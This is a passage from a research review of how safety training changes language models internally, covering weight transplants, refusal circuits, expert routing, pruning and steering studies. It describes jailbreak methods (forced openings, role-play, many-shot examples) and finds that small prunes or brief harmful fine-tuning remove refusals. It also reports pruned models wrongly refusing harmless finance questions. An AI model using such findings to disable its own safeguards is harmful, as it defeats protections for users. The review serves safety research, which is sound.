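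The artificial language may also exaggerate the change. Before safety training, nothing in the model's training encouraged it to group the unsafe combinations together, whereas a language model's training text includes a great deal about bombs and burglary. Supervised training, the method closest to safe-response fine-tuning, produced less separation than DPO or unlearning, which also trains the model away from the unsafe answer.

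When a jailbreak succeeded in the artificial language, the weight update from fine-tuning barely changed how the model processed it, and the resulting activations resembled those for safe inputs. The model's learned safety response depended on a signal that these jailbreaks did not trigger.

### Moving weights between models

Another way to test what an update does is to copy part of it into a model that lacks it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. One pair was based on Llama-3.1-8B. The other was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it with safety training on about 15,000 examples. The DeepSeek model could already reason and answer questions, so this pair isolates safety training better than a comparison with a purely pretrained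 model would.

The researchers kept only the harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. On 100 such prompts for the DeepSeek pair, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. On 100 harmless prompts, copying the MLP weights produced 33 unnecessary refusals, and copying the attention weights produced 2. The safety-trained model had wrongly refused all of the harmless prompts, so these figures overstate how often unnecessary refusals would occur in ordinary use.

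MLPs contain several times as many weights as attention in these models, which may explain part of the gap. Neither transplant restored refusal on 31 of the prompts, or more if the 61 and the 8 overlap, so some refusals seem to need both kinds of weights together.

Zong and colleagues also copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, adding at each step the block that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two model pairs and three sets of prompts. This is weak evidence that refusal is located in one place, because the block did little by itself. It produced 13 refusals on the 100 prompts, while the next best block produced 11. In the Llama pair, it never produced more than 2 refusals on 30 prompts, and on one set of prompts no single block produced any, so a tie-break based on other safe answers decided the order.

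The blocks also interact. On the 100 prompts, the number of refusals rose from 13 to 64 as the researchers added six blocks, then fell to 61 when they added the seventh and last. On a smaller set, adding the seventh block cut refusals of harmful prompts from 24 to 19 and raised refusals of harmless ones from 9 to 11.

Transplants show where the relevant weights are but not how they work, as Zong and colleagues acknowledge. The model would refuse more often if the new weights in layers 8 to 11 made it better at recognizing harm, or if they turned existing recognition into a signal that unchanged later layers convert into refusal words.

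### No single set of refusal weights

Pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, so safety training does not have to build refusal from nothing. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons responsible for refusals in three pretrained models. They froze the weights and trained a mask that switched MLP neurons on or off. The goal was for the neurons left on to produce refusals and for the rest to produce harmful answers.

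The resulting "refusal circuits" contained less than 1% of the neurons. Each model refused every request in a new set of harmful prompts when only its circuit was active in the MLPs, compared with 16% to 48% for the full models. Removing the circuit eliminated refusals and, on another test, raised the rate of harmful answers from 33–48% to around 90%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

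The mask's training included no harmless requests, so a circuit that refused every request would have met the training objective equally well. The circuit may therefore produce refusals without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The finding is more about how the model produces refusals than about how it recognises harm.

Yu and colleagues then followed Llama-3-8B through supervised safety training, starting the search at each checkpoint from the circuit found at the previous one. Neighbouring circuits overlapped by 98% at first and by 78% after 20 checkpoints, which suggests gradual change. But when they ran independent searches on a single checkpoint, the circuits overlapped by only 26% on average. A model therefore contains many sets of neurons that can produce refusals, so finding a different set is weak evidence that the model has changed how it refuses.

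### Sending requests to different experts

In some models, training can also change which parts of the network process a request. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In OLMoE, a small open model, the router selects 8 of 64 experts in every layer. Safety training could make such a model safer by changing the experts that produce harmful answers, or by changing the router so that it sends harmful requests to other experts.

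Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested whether safety training repairs harmful experts or routes prompts away from them. They recorded which experts the original OLMoE model used while reading jailbreak prompts, then forced a safety-trained version to use the same experts while reading the same prompts and let it answer normally. If training had repaired the harmful experts, the answers should have stayed safe.

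They compared ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights with their own method, RASA. RASA finds the experts that a model uses more for successful jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests, and trains only those experts while the router stays fixed. It then trains the router to treat jailbreaks like plain harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmless answers under three kinds of attack.

| Disguise | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routing → original routing | RASA, own routing → original routing |
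|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 0.47 | 0.99 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| Fictional framing | 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| Persuasive wording | 0.24 | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.96 |

Full fine-tuning made the model almost perfectly safe against these attacks, but much of that safety disappeared when the original routing was restored. The same happened in Mixtral, a larger model, where the share of harmless answers fell by about 0.4. Fine-tuning had left many of the harmful experts still able to do harm, but had changed the routing so that the model used them less. This resembles the detour in GPT-2, where the toxic neurons also remained after training.

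Rerouting explained only part of the improvement. With the original routing, the fully fine-tuned model was still safer than the original model. It kept about 27% of its improvement on altered characters, 49% on fictional framing and 41% on persuasive wording. Liang and colleagues accept that ordinary fine-tuning partly repaired the experts.

The comparison also favours RASA. It trains experts under a fixed router, so forcing the original routing keeps them close to their training conditions. Full fine-tuning changes the experts and the router together, so its experts may work badly with any other routing, even if training has made them safer. A second experiment avoids this problem but tests only RASA. When Liang and colleagues reset the repaired experts to their original weights, the share of harmless answers fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered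 it only to 0.92.

The router selects experts based on the residual stream, so after safety training it may send a disguised request to different experts because its own weights have changed or because earlier layers now represent the request differently. A change in routing alone therefore doesn't show whether the model's recognition of harm has changed. Researchers could separate the two causes by running the original router on the fine-tuned model's residual stream and checking which experts it selects.

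### Few weights, kept knowledge, unchanged recognition

Discussions of safety training often treat three claims as one: that the training changes few weights, that the model keeps its knowledge, and that the model recognizes harm as it did before. Each can be true while the others are false.

The claim about weights is ambiguous because it could mean that few weights change or that the changes are small. DPO changed weights throughout GPT-2 by tiny amounts. Yu and colleagues made models safer by training only the weights in a refusal circuit, and pruning studies also find sparse sets of weights on which safety depends. The size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a model whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text to one whose pretraining ended with safety-related text. DPO eroded refusals less in the model trained on safety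 text, although a check on one pair of runs found the same average weight change in both, about 0.0017 per layer relative to the weights' size.

Evidence that knowledge survives safety training usually shows that a model can still produce harmful text. Rescaling seven neurons made GPT-2 as toxic as it was before training, and restoring the original routing brought back many of OLMoE's harmful answers. Neither result measures how well the model recognizes harmful requests. A model could retain all its information about breaking into houses and still become better or worse at recognizing a disguised request for it.

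The two-coordinate example shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. The update changes one of the layer's four weights, and the layer still passes on the task information unchanged. The update would raise the accuracy of a probe on the layer's output from chance to 100%, but would not affect a probe on its input.

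## What pruning shows about recognising, refusing and producing harm

Moving weights between models shows which weights can make a model refuse. Pruning removes weights to find which ones a model needs to produce, refuse and recognise harm, and whether these are the same weights.

### The weights that refusal depends on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, pruned two Llama-2 chat models to find the weights behind their refusals. These weights are hard to isolate because refusing draws on general ability. To turn down a request for steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand the sentence, recognise that fraud is illegal and write a coherent reply. When the researchers pruned the weights that mattered most for refusals, the smaller of the two models lost its safety, and its average accuracy on six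 ordinary tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

They therefore ranked the weights twice, by importance for refusing harmful requests and by importance for following ordinary instructions. They then pruned only those that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights this way raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while accuracy on the ordinary tests stayed above 50%. They got similar results by splitting each weight matrix into components called ranks and removing fewer than 100 of 4,096, or about 2.5%. They counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, so the success rate measures how often the model didn't refuse, regardless of whether its answers were useful.

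Wei and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads. More than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet pruning the heads with the most accurate probes removed refusals less effectively than pruning the selected weights. Many heads that carried information about harm may therefore have contributed little to refusals. The comparison is uneven, though, because an attention head is a much coarser target than a single weight, and the probes did not cover the MLPs.

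If safety depends on so few weights, freezing them might preserve it during later training. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smaller model on ordinary, harmless instructions, which is known to weaken safety. Without freezing, the model answered 53% of harmful requests after 10 examples and 94% after 100. Freezing the most safety-relevant 48% of the weights lowered the rate after 10 examples to 34% but did not change the rate after 100. Even with 67% frozen, the model answered 89% after 100 examples.

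They suggest that fine-tuning created new routes around the frozen weights, much like the detour that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2. A frozen weight can only act on the states that reach it, and training the other weights can change those states. Later results conflict, however. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, cite two other research groups that preserved safety by freezing regions they had identified with different methods.

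### Scoring weights for harmful output

Wei and colleagues looked for weights that support refusals. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues looked instead for weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. For a harmful request paired with a harmful answer, the loss is

L = −log p(harmful answer | request)

and each weight w receives the score

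I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

The derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting w to zero changes the weight by −w, so the loss changes by approximately −I(w). Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2. The score is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, and removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. If the derivative were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. Wei and colleagues had used the absolute value of this score, which treats the two cases alike. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and pruned only weights with negative scores, because those weights help produce the harmful answer.

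They averaged the scores over 412 harmful answers and calculated separate scores on 412 ordinary tasks. For the ordinary tasks they did take the absolute value, to protect any weight with a large influence in either direction. They then pruned the candidate weights that were not protected, which made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

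### What the pruned models could no longer do

The main experiments used aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how willingly and specifically it helped with the harmful request. To get past refusals, the researchers forced answers to begin as if the model had agreed to help. Under this attack, pruning lowered the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.17 to almost zero for Qwen2.5-14B.

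A harder test added an attack that disabled the models' ability to refuse. On requests from the collection that had supplied the pruning data, pruning could still cut harmful output by 92% to 97% while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 10 percentage points. Unable to refuse, the pruned models often wrote repetitive or incoherent text. The effect was weaker on a different collection of requests. Llama's score under the same attack fell from 0.67 before pruning to 0.35 after, so about half of its harmful output remained.

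The effect of pruning also varied across other jailbreaks. Pruning reduced harmful output by more than 99% in all three models when the attack combined translation with role-play. When the prompt contained 256 invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the reduction was above 90% in the Qwen models but only 44% in Llama. With 16 such examples, the pruned Llama was no safer than the original.

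The models kept most of their ordinary abilities after pruning, but they followed instructions less well and became more cautious. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2% before pruning. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions but often apologised first. Orgad and colleagues had expected some spillover, because models learn to refuse certain financial requests, and harmless ones resemble them.

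Three controls make it unlikely that pruning any small set of weights would have done the same:

- Removing equally many random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect on harmful output or ordinary ability.
- Removing the next weights in the ranking reduced harmful output less, especially under the strongest attack.
- Removing weights that scored highly for factual knowledge lowered trivia accuracy and harmful output roughly in step, so the method does not separate every ability from the rest of the model.

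The same weights also seem to contribute to several kinds of harmful output. The researchers selected weights using requests from one category, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, after removing requests that belonged to both. Harmful output fell substantially for almost every pair of categories. The weights selected for different categories overlapped considerably with each other but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions.

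By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2's harmfulness directions differed by category, so a model may recognise different harms in partly different ways but rely on shared weights to write about them. Those weights might support harmful content itself, or they might support answering any request that resembles those the model has learned to refuse. The refusals of ordinary financial questions are some evidence for the second possibility.

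### Producing, refusing, explaining and detecting

Orgad and colleagues then compared four abilities using the same harmful requests. They asked the models to carry out a request, to explain why it was harmful, and to say whether it was harmful, yes or no. The first task tests both production and refusal. For the yes-or-no question, they added harmless counterparts. The table shows the effect of pruning the weights for harmful output.

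| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |

Except for the refusal rates, these figures come from answers whose opening words the researchers supplied. Without those words, the pruned models refused nearly every request for an explanation, and Qwen also refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions. When the supplied words prevented a refusal, both models could still explain and identify harm reasonably well, but they could barely produce it.

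The pruned Llama still identified every harmful request, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, so the results on harmful requests alone understate how much detection worsened. Pruning may have made the model more likely to answer "yes" without removing the information that separates the two kinds of request. Its answers are not enough to determine whether this happened, and Orgad and colleagues did not probe the pruned models' internal states.

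They also pruned weights that refusals depend on, using two methods. Llama's refusal rate fell from 85% to about 10%, and both models readily produced harmful answers. Either production or refusal can therefore fail while the other survives, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. This is good evidence that the two rely on partly different weights.

Refusal and recognition were harder to separate. With its refusal weights removed, Qwen identified only 18% of harmful requests under one pruning method and 63% under the other. Llama instead called many harmless requests harmful. Explanations also got worse. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, one pruned Qwen model replied that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. Some of this may be general damage to the model, because the method that produced this reply removed about 2,600 times as many weights as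 the other. Still, the results don't fit the idea that refusal can be removed without affecting the model's judgment of harm.

Orgad and colleagues could not selectively prune harm detection in Llama, because trivia accuracy and coherence declined with it. Recognising harm in this model seems to depend on the same weights as understanding language in general, which would also explain why Wei and colleagues could read harmfulness from so many attention heads.

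When asked whether requests were harmful, the pruned Qwen model answered "no" for all the harmful ones and for the harmless ones as well. But it still refused 81% of harmful requests when asked to carry them out, so it must have kept much of its ability to recognise harm. Pruning may mainly have stopped it from answering "yes". That would also fit its drop from 0.66 to 0.51 on a set of ordinary tests that includes yes-or-no questions.

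To find out if pruning had erased the knowledge behind harmful answers, the researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples. This restored much of the harmful output. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the models everything their answers contained, so most of that knowledge must have survived. But the recovery was partial. Another model scored the answers out of 10 for how useful they would be to someone with bad intentions. After the same fine-tuning, the unpruned models had a median score of 9, and the pruned models received low scores more often. Some of the pruned models' answers had the format of a harmful reply but no usable detail. One answer to a request for a poem praising genocide condemned it instead.

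### When harmful output becomes separable

Because these results come from aligned models, Orgad and colleagues ran the same search on pretrained models to see what training contributed. They removed more and more weights and recorded how far harmful output fell before trivia accuracy dropped by a set amount. When that amount was 5 percentage points, harmful output fell by 92% in the aligned Llama but by only 48% in its pretrained version. Harmful output fell by more than 90% even in the pretrained Qwen models. These models also refused some requests before any instruction tuning, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of safe behaviour.

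OLMo-3's published checkpoints show where in training the change occurred. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful output that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points.

| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Forced opening | Forced opening, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
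| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seemed to work well as long as the model could refuse. Pruning raised the refusal rate from 46% to 96%, but most of the benefit disappeared once the researchers disabled refusal, so it had mainly made the model refuse more. After preference training, pruning reduced harmful output even when the model could not refuse.

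The 10-point limit on lost accuracy is generous, since it is nearly a quarter of OLMo-3's original score on the trivia questions. With a 5-point limit, the reductions with refusal disabled were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8% for the last three checkpoints, so the jump after preference training remains. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, fits the same pattern. Its reduction within the 10-point limit was 39.7%, about the same as OLMo-3's after supervised fine-tuning.

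Taken at face value, this suggests that supervised training on safe responses teaches a model to refuse but does little to separate its ability to produce harmful output from its other abilities, possibly because supervised training, unlike DPO, doesn't train on rejected answers. Training on those answers may let DPO change the weights the model uses to continue a harmful answer, which supervised training can leave almost untouched.

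The evidence is too limited to establish that. It comes from a single sequence of checkpoints in which preference training came after supervised fine-tuning, so extra training of either kind might have had the same effect. Orgad and colleagues accept that a controlled experiment is needed to tell whether DPO itself was responsible. Such an experiment would train copies of one model on the same safety examples for the same amount of training, using the supervised loss for some copies and the preference loss for others.

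Model size matters too. Among the aligned Qwen2.5 models, harmful output was not separable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with considerable side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. A larger model might show some separation after supervised training alone.

In OLMo-3, the weights needed for harmful output also changed later than the moral subspace, which rotated during supervised fine-tuning and then hardly moved. Those weights can apparently change while the model's representation of moral content stays nearly constant.

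### A gate and a reorganisation

Orgad and colleagues describe safety training in two ways that seem to conflict. They say it adds a gate that makes the model refuse harmful requests without changing its underlying abilities. They also say alignment reorganises the model, so that harmful output comes to depend on a small set of weights that ordinary tasks hardly need.

Both can be true, because what a model can do doesn't determine which weights it needs to do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes an answer whenever a total score exceeds 1. General weights, which serve every kind of text, contribute 1.5, and a small specialised set adds 0.8 on harmful requests. Suppose alignment also subtracts 1 on harmful requests, and this resistance remains even after a jailbreak has disabled the refusal.

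| Request and model | Total | Total without the specialised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, base model | 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Harmful request, aligned model after a jailbreak | 1.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Harmless request, either model | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both models can write the harmful answer, so alignment has not removed the ability. In the base model, pruning the specialised weights makes no difference, because the general weights alone are enough. In the aligned model, the same pruning brings the total below 1, and the model can no longer write the harmful answer, while harmless answers are unaffected. The specialised weights have become necessary even though neither they nor the general weights have changed. Small changes spread over the rest of the network, like those DPO made in GPT-2, could supply the resistance.

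The example also shows that weights can be necessary for harmful output without being sufficient. The specialised weights contribute only 0.8, so they could not produce a harmful answer alone. Orgad and colleagues make the same point about real models, which collapse if only the selected weights remain. Harmful output also depends on much of the model's general ability to use language. The selected weights are necessary only in the model as it stands, since a little harmful fine-tuning restored much of the harmful output without them.

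Alignment may still have directly changed the weights that produce harmful output, which is closer to what Orgad and colleagues mean by saying that alignment compresses the mechanism. Their results do not distinguish this possibility from the one in the example. Orgad and colleagues also suggest that alignment restructures how models encode harmfulness, but they compared pretrained and aligned models only on producing harmful text. They tested explaining and detecting harm only in aligned models, so the comparison gives no evidence that recognition changed.

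The location of the weights gives some support to the idea of a gate. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers removed refusals as effectively as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful output, pruning any range of a quarter of the layers or less was not enough, and in the Qwen models even pruning half the layers did not reproduce the full effect. However, the refusal weights came from Wei and colleagues' method, which selects far more weights. A few layers of that set probably contain hundreds of times as many weights as the entire set for harmful output, so the comparison is uneven.

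### The dispute over safety regions

Wei and colleagues' work encouraged the idea that safety occupies a definite region of a model's weights. If so, different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same region. Li and colleagues tested this with four published methods, including Wei and colleagues' scores. They ran each method on ten datasets and compared the resulting regions. They measured overlap as the number of weights in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. They then repeated the measurement after removing weights that were also important for ordinary tasks.

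| What the method selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without weights for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, by effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Whole neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights in a small fine-tuned add-on | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

They could not reproduce the remaining method, which selects whole layers. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable region independent of the dataset.

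Overlap across ten regions is a strict measure, though. Suppose a true region exists and each dataset independently finds 90% of it, with no false alarms. Any two results would overlap by about 0.82, but all ten by only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Several values in the table are therefore compatible with a real region that the methods find imperfectly.

The method that selects neurons used nine datasets from one source and the original dataset from another. Adding a ninth dataset from the shared source lowered the overlap by 3.3%, whereas adding the original dataset last lowered it by 23.7%. Noise alone would not produce that difference, and the region depended on where the requests came from.

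The selected weights can be important even when overlap is low. Yu and colleagues' refusal circuits also differed between searches on the same model, and Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over when researchers freeze a region. There may be no single set of weights that makes up the safety region.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety in directions of weight change rather than in individual weights. They tested developers' own aligned models and base models that they had fine-tuned themselves on responses labelled safe. They subtracted the weights before training from the weights after it, and ranked the directions in this difference by how much of the change each one accounted for. If the top directions encoded safety, later harmful training should have affected them more than useful training did.

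They fine-tuned the safe models again, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and found that about the same share of each new update lay along the top directions. Keeping only that part of the update increased both mathematical ability and harmfulness more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Any training therefore seems to have a strong effect along the top directions.

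The researchers then trained models on data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting updates. The training raised one Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 0.61 to 0.73 and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the top directions from these updates lowered harmfulness and mathematical ability together. In the models trained on safe responses, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. Models trained with DPO gave similar results.

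Ponkshe and colleagues show that the leading directions fail to isolate safety, but a small and scattered set of weights could still be necessary for harmful output. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Orgad and colleagues, who reduced harmful output with little loss of other abilities. The two methods can detect different things. If every weight changed by the same amount in training, a set containing 0.001% of the weights would account for 0.001% of the squared change, and the leading directions could easily miss it.

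Ponkshe and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about internal states. They compared the directions in which states varied most for mathematics problems and for two collections of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems, so the comparison gave no evidence of a distinct safety subspace. There could still be a harmfulness direction, because harmful and harmless prompts could vary along the same hundred directions and have different averages along one more, which a linear probe would easily detect. Linear probes do separate the two kinds of prompt in both base and aligned models, so a harm signal can be easy to read while accounting for only a small part of the variation in the model's states.

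## Does the evidence from refusal training apply to rewritten safe responses?

Most of the evidence about how safety training changes a model internally comes from models trained to refuse. Weng and colleagues counted refusal words, Zhao and colleagues compared refused requests with answered ones, and Wei and colleagues pruned the weights responsible for refusals. Cheung and Yang fine-tuned models on rewritten answers, but their training chats contained no harmful requests, and they measured directions for warmth and compliance, not recognition of harm. None of these studies measured recognition of harm before and after training on rewritten answers to harmful requests, so claims about such training must be inferred from related experiments.

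### Two models with the same refusals

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked whether two models that refuse equally reliably can still differ internally. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies each of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The training data had 1,000 prompts, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. One copy trained only on the safe responses, and the other trained on the harmful responses first and then on the same safe ones. Afterwards, both copies complied with fewer than 1% of the 320 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.

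The paper does not describe the style of the safe responses. The replies it prints from a trained model begin with "I can't help with that" or "I won't help with that", so the model was probably trained on plain refusals. The experiment uses the right training method for this question, but it probably doesn't use rewritten safe responses.

To look behind the refusals, the researchers converted internal states into words. Applying the unembedding directly to a middle layer can mislead, because later layers would still have changed the state. They therefore multiplied each state u by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final state on average:

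token scores = unembedding(normalise(J·u))

They estimated J separately for each layer of each model, using 1,000 samples of ordinary text. They then ran the models on 800 harmful prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring tokens at four points in each answer, from its first token to three quarters of the way through.

A larger language model rated whether each token named something concrete and relevant, and in a separate pass assigned the token a role. It was given the prompt, the type of hazard and the token, but not which copy or layer the token came from. The researchers counted only tokens that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, such as "phishing" in response to a request about deception. Words for recognising or preventing the harm had separate roles and were not counted. Human annotators confirmed 107 of 110 tokens that the judge had rated as explicit hazards, but they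 did not check the roles.

The copies with earlier harmful training had a slightly higher number of harmful concepts among their top 20 tokens. The researchers then trained both groups of copies on harmful examples to see how quickly harmful behaviour returned.

| Model size | Extra harmful concepts per 20 tokens | Harmful compliance after 200 harmful examples: safe training only | Harmful compliance after 200 harmful examples: earlier harmful training |
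|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4B | 0.11 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7B | 0.07 | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The gap in concepts, averaged over the middle and later layers, was 0.106 at 4 billion parameters, or about one extra harmful word in every nine or ten lists. It peaked at 0.255 near the middle of the network. The behavioural gap was clearest in the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, the four-point difference was smaller than the typical variation between training runs, and at 4 billion the behavioural gap had disappeared by 800 harmful examples.

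The size of the internal gap also depends heavily on the tool used to measure it. In a check on one training run per model size, applying the unembedding without J removed the gap in the smallest model and more than halved it in the 4-billion-parameter model. Using one matrix from the original model for both copies raised the 4-billion-parameter model's gap from 0.121 to 0.302. Each copy also wrote its own answer, so differences in wording could explain some of the gap at later points in the text.

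The harmful stage of training also updated the weights more often than the safe stage, after every 4 examples rather than every 64, at the same learning rate. It therefore made 250 updates, while the safe stage made about 16. It would be surprising if so few updates had removed every trace of the harmful training.

Even so, those 16 updates left harmful compliance close to zero in models that had just been trained on harmful answers. This fits the view that supervised training on safe text can correct behaviour without resetting the states behind it. But Yang, Yan and colleagues compared two training histories, and showing what safe training changed would require comparing one model before and after it. They also measured how readily harmful content surfaces, which is different from how well a model recognises harm. Words related to fraud could surface more readily in a model without making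 it any better or worse at recognising a fraudulent request.

### What a model knows about a question it refuses

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied numerical questions that chat models often refuse to answer, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share who abuse drugs. The three models they used, two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B-Chat, refused 63% of the questions on average. To get answers, they used two jailbreaks, one with five invented question-and-answer pairs and another that asked the model to play an amoral character.

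They then gave each model a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of an occupation, country, politician or fictional person. They trained a linear probe on the internal state at the last token to predict the number the jailbroken model had given. The sentence did not mention IQ or drugs, so the probe could use only what the model represents about the subject by default. For the larger Gemma model, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the jailbroken model's answers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Correlations were lower for the other two models, but many were still around 0.6.

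To test what instruction tuning had changed, the researchers trained probes on the base models' internal states and answers, then applied them to the tuned models. For many questions about countries and occupations, these probes predicted the tuned models' jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the tuned models. The base-model probes often failed for politicians and fictional people, but in many of those cases the probes trained on the tuned models also did badly.

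This suggests that much of the refused information remains after tuning in a similar linear form. However, correlation doesn't measure changes in the scale or average of the predictions, so it would be the same if tuning had lowered every predicted IQ by 20 points. The reported results also come from the best layer for each question, which makes them look somewhat stronger. A probe might also predict a model's answers about IQ from related information, such as how much education an occupation requires, without the model having stored a number for IQ.

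Shrivastava and Holtzman also asked the tuned models to compare pairs, such as which of two occupations had the higher average IQ. For two of the questions about occupations, the rankings from these comparisons correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions in the larger Gemma model. They take this as a sign that the model uses the information when it makes judgments. But they needed a jailbreak to get the comparisons too, so we can infer little from them about the model's ordinary behaviour.

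None of this evidence measures whether the model recognises harm. Training could change that recognition without changing the knowledge that was measured. The neutral sentences contained no request, so they contained nothing harmful to recognise. Some of the refusals may also have been unrelated to harm. For example, a model probably declines to guess a fictional person's age because it has no basis for an answer.

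### From a bare refusal to a safe alternative

A refusal can also include an explanation or a safe alternative, which brings it closer to a rewritten answer. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested in *ALTSTEER* whether steering could produce such answers without training. They worked mainly with the aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Their refusal direction, r, is the average state for harmful requests that the model refused minus the average for harmful requests that it answered. Because both groups are harmful, it should contain less information about harm than a direction that compares harmful requests with harmless ones. For the alternative direction, v, they gave the model the same harmful requests under two instructions. One asked only for a short refusal, and the other asked for a refusal, a reason and a safe alternative. They subtracted the average state under the short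 instruction from the average under the longer one, then removed the part that lay along the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (v·r / r·r) r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and v is (2, 3), then v′ is (0, 3).

When the model's state for a request resembled the refusal direction, they added both the refusal direction and the alternative direction while the model wrote its answer. The refusal direction started strong and faded as the alternative direction grew stronger. The table shows Llama's results on four sets of harmful requests, graded by GPT-4o. An answer that explained the danger also counted as having an alternative.

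| Steering | Answers with an alternative | Share of those that leaked harmful detail | Answers with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Refusal direction only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Alternative direction only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Both | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |

Qwen already gave alternatives in 89.8% of its answers, and steering made almost no difference.

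Refusing and offering an alternative seem to be controlled partly separately. When Kwon and colleagues raised the strength of the alternative direction from 0.5 to 1 and held the refusal direction at 1.5, alternatives rose from 33% to 75% while refusals fell only from 86% to 84%. Quadrupling the strength of the refusal direction, with the alternative direction held at 1, raised refusals from 78% to 85% and hardly changed the number of alternatives. Some of this separation comes from the method, since they had removed the overlap between the two directions. The directions also interact, because adding the refusal direction made the alternatives less likely to include harmful detail.

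Kwon and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the model's state and the refusal direction as the model wrote. It began at about 0.08 to 0.10, crossed zero around the 25th token and settled near −0.05, as the text moved from "I can't" to "However, I can". By the paper's formula, the refusal steering still had 78% of its initial strength at the 25th token, so its fading is unlikely to explain the whole shift. They do not regard this pattern as proof of the mechanism.

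In one test, the researchers steered the model towards refusal until the end of the first sentence, then switched to steering it towards alternatives. Only 11% to 12% of the answers combined a refusal with an alternative, slightly fewer than without steering. Whether an answer continues past the refusal therefore seems to depend on the model's state while it is still writing the refusal.

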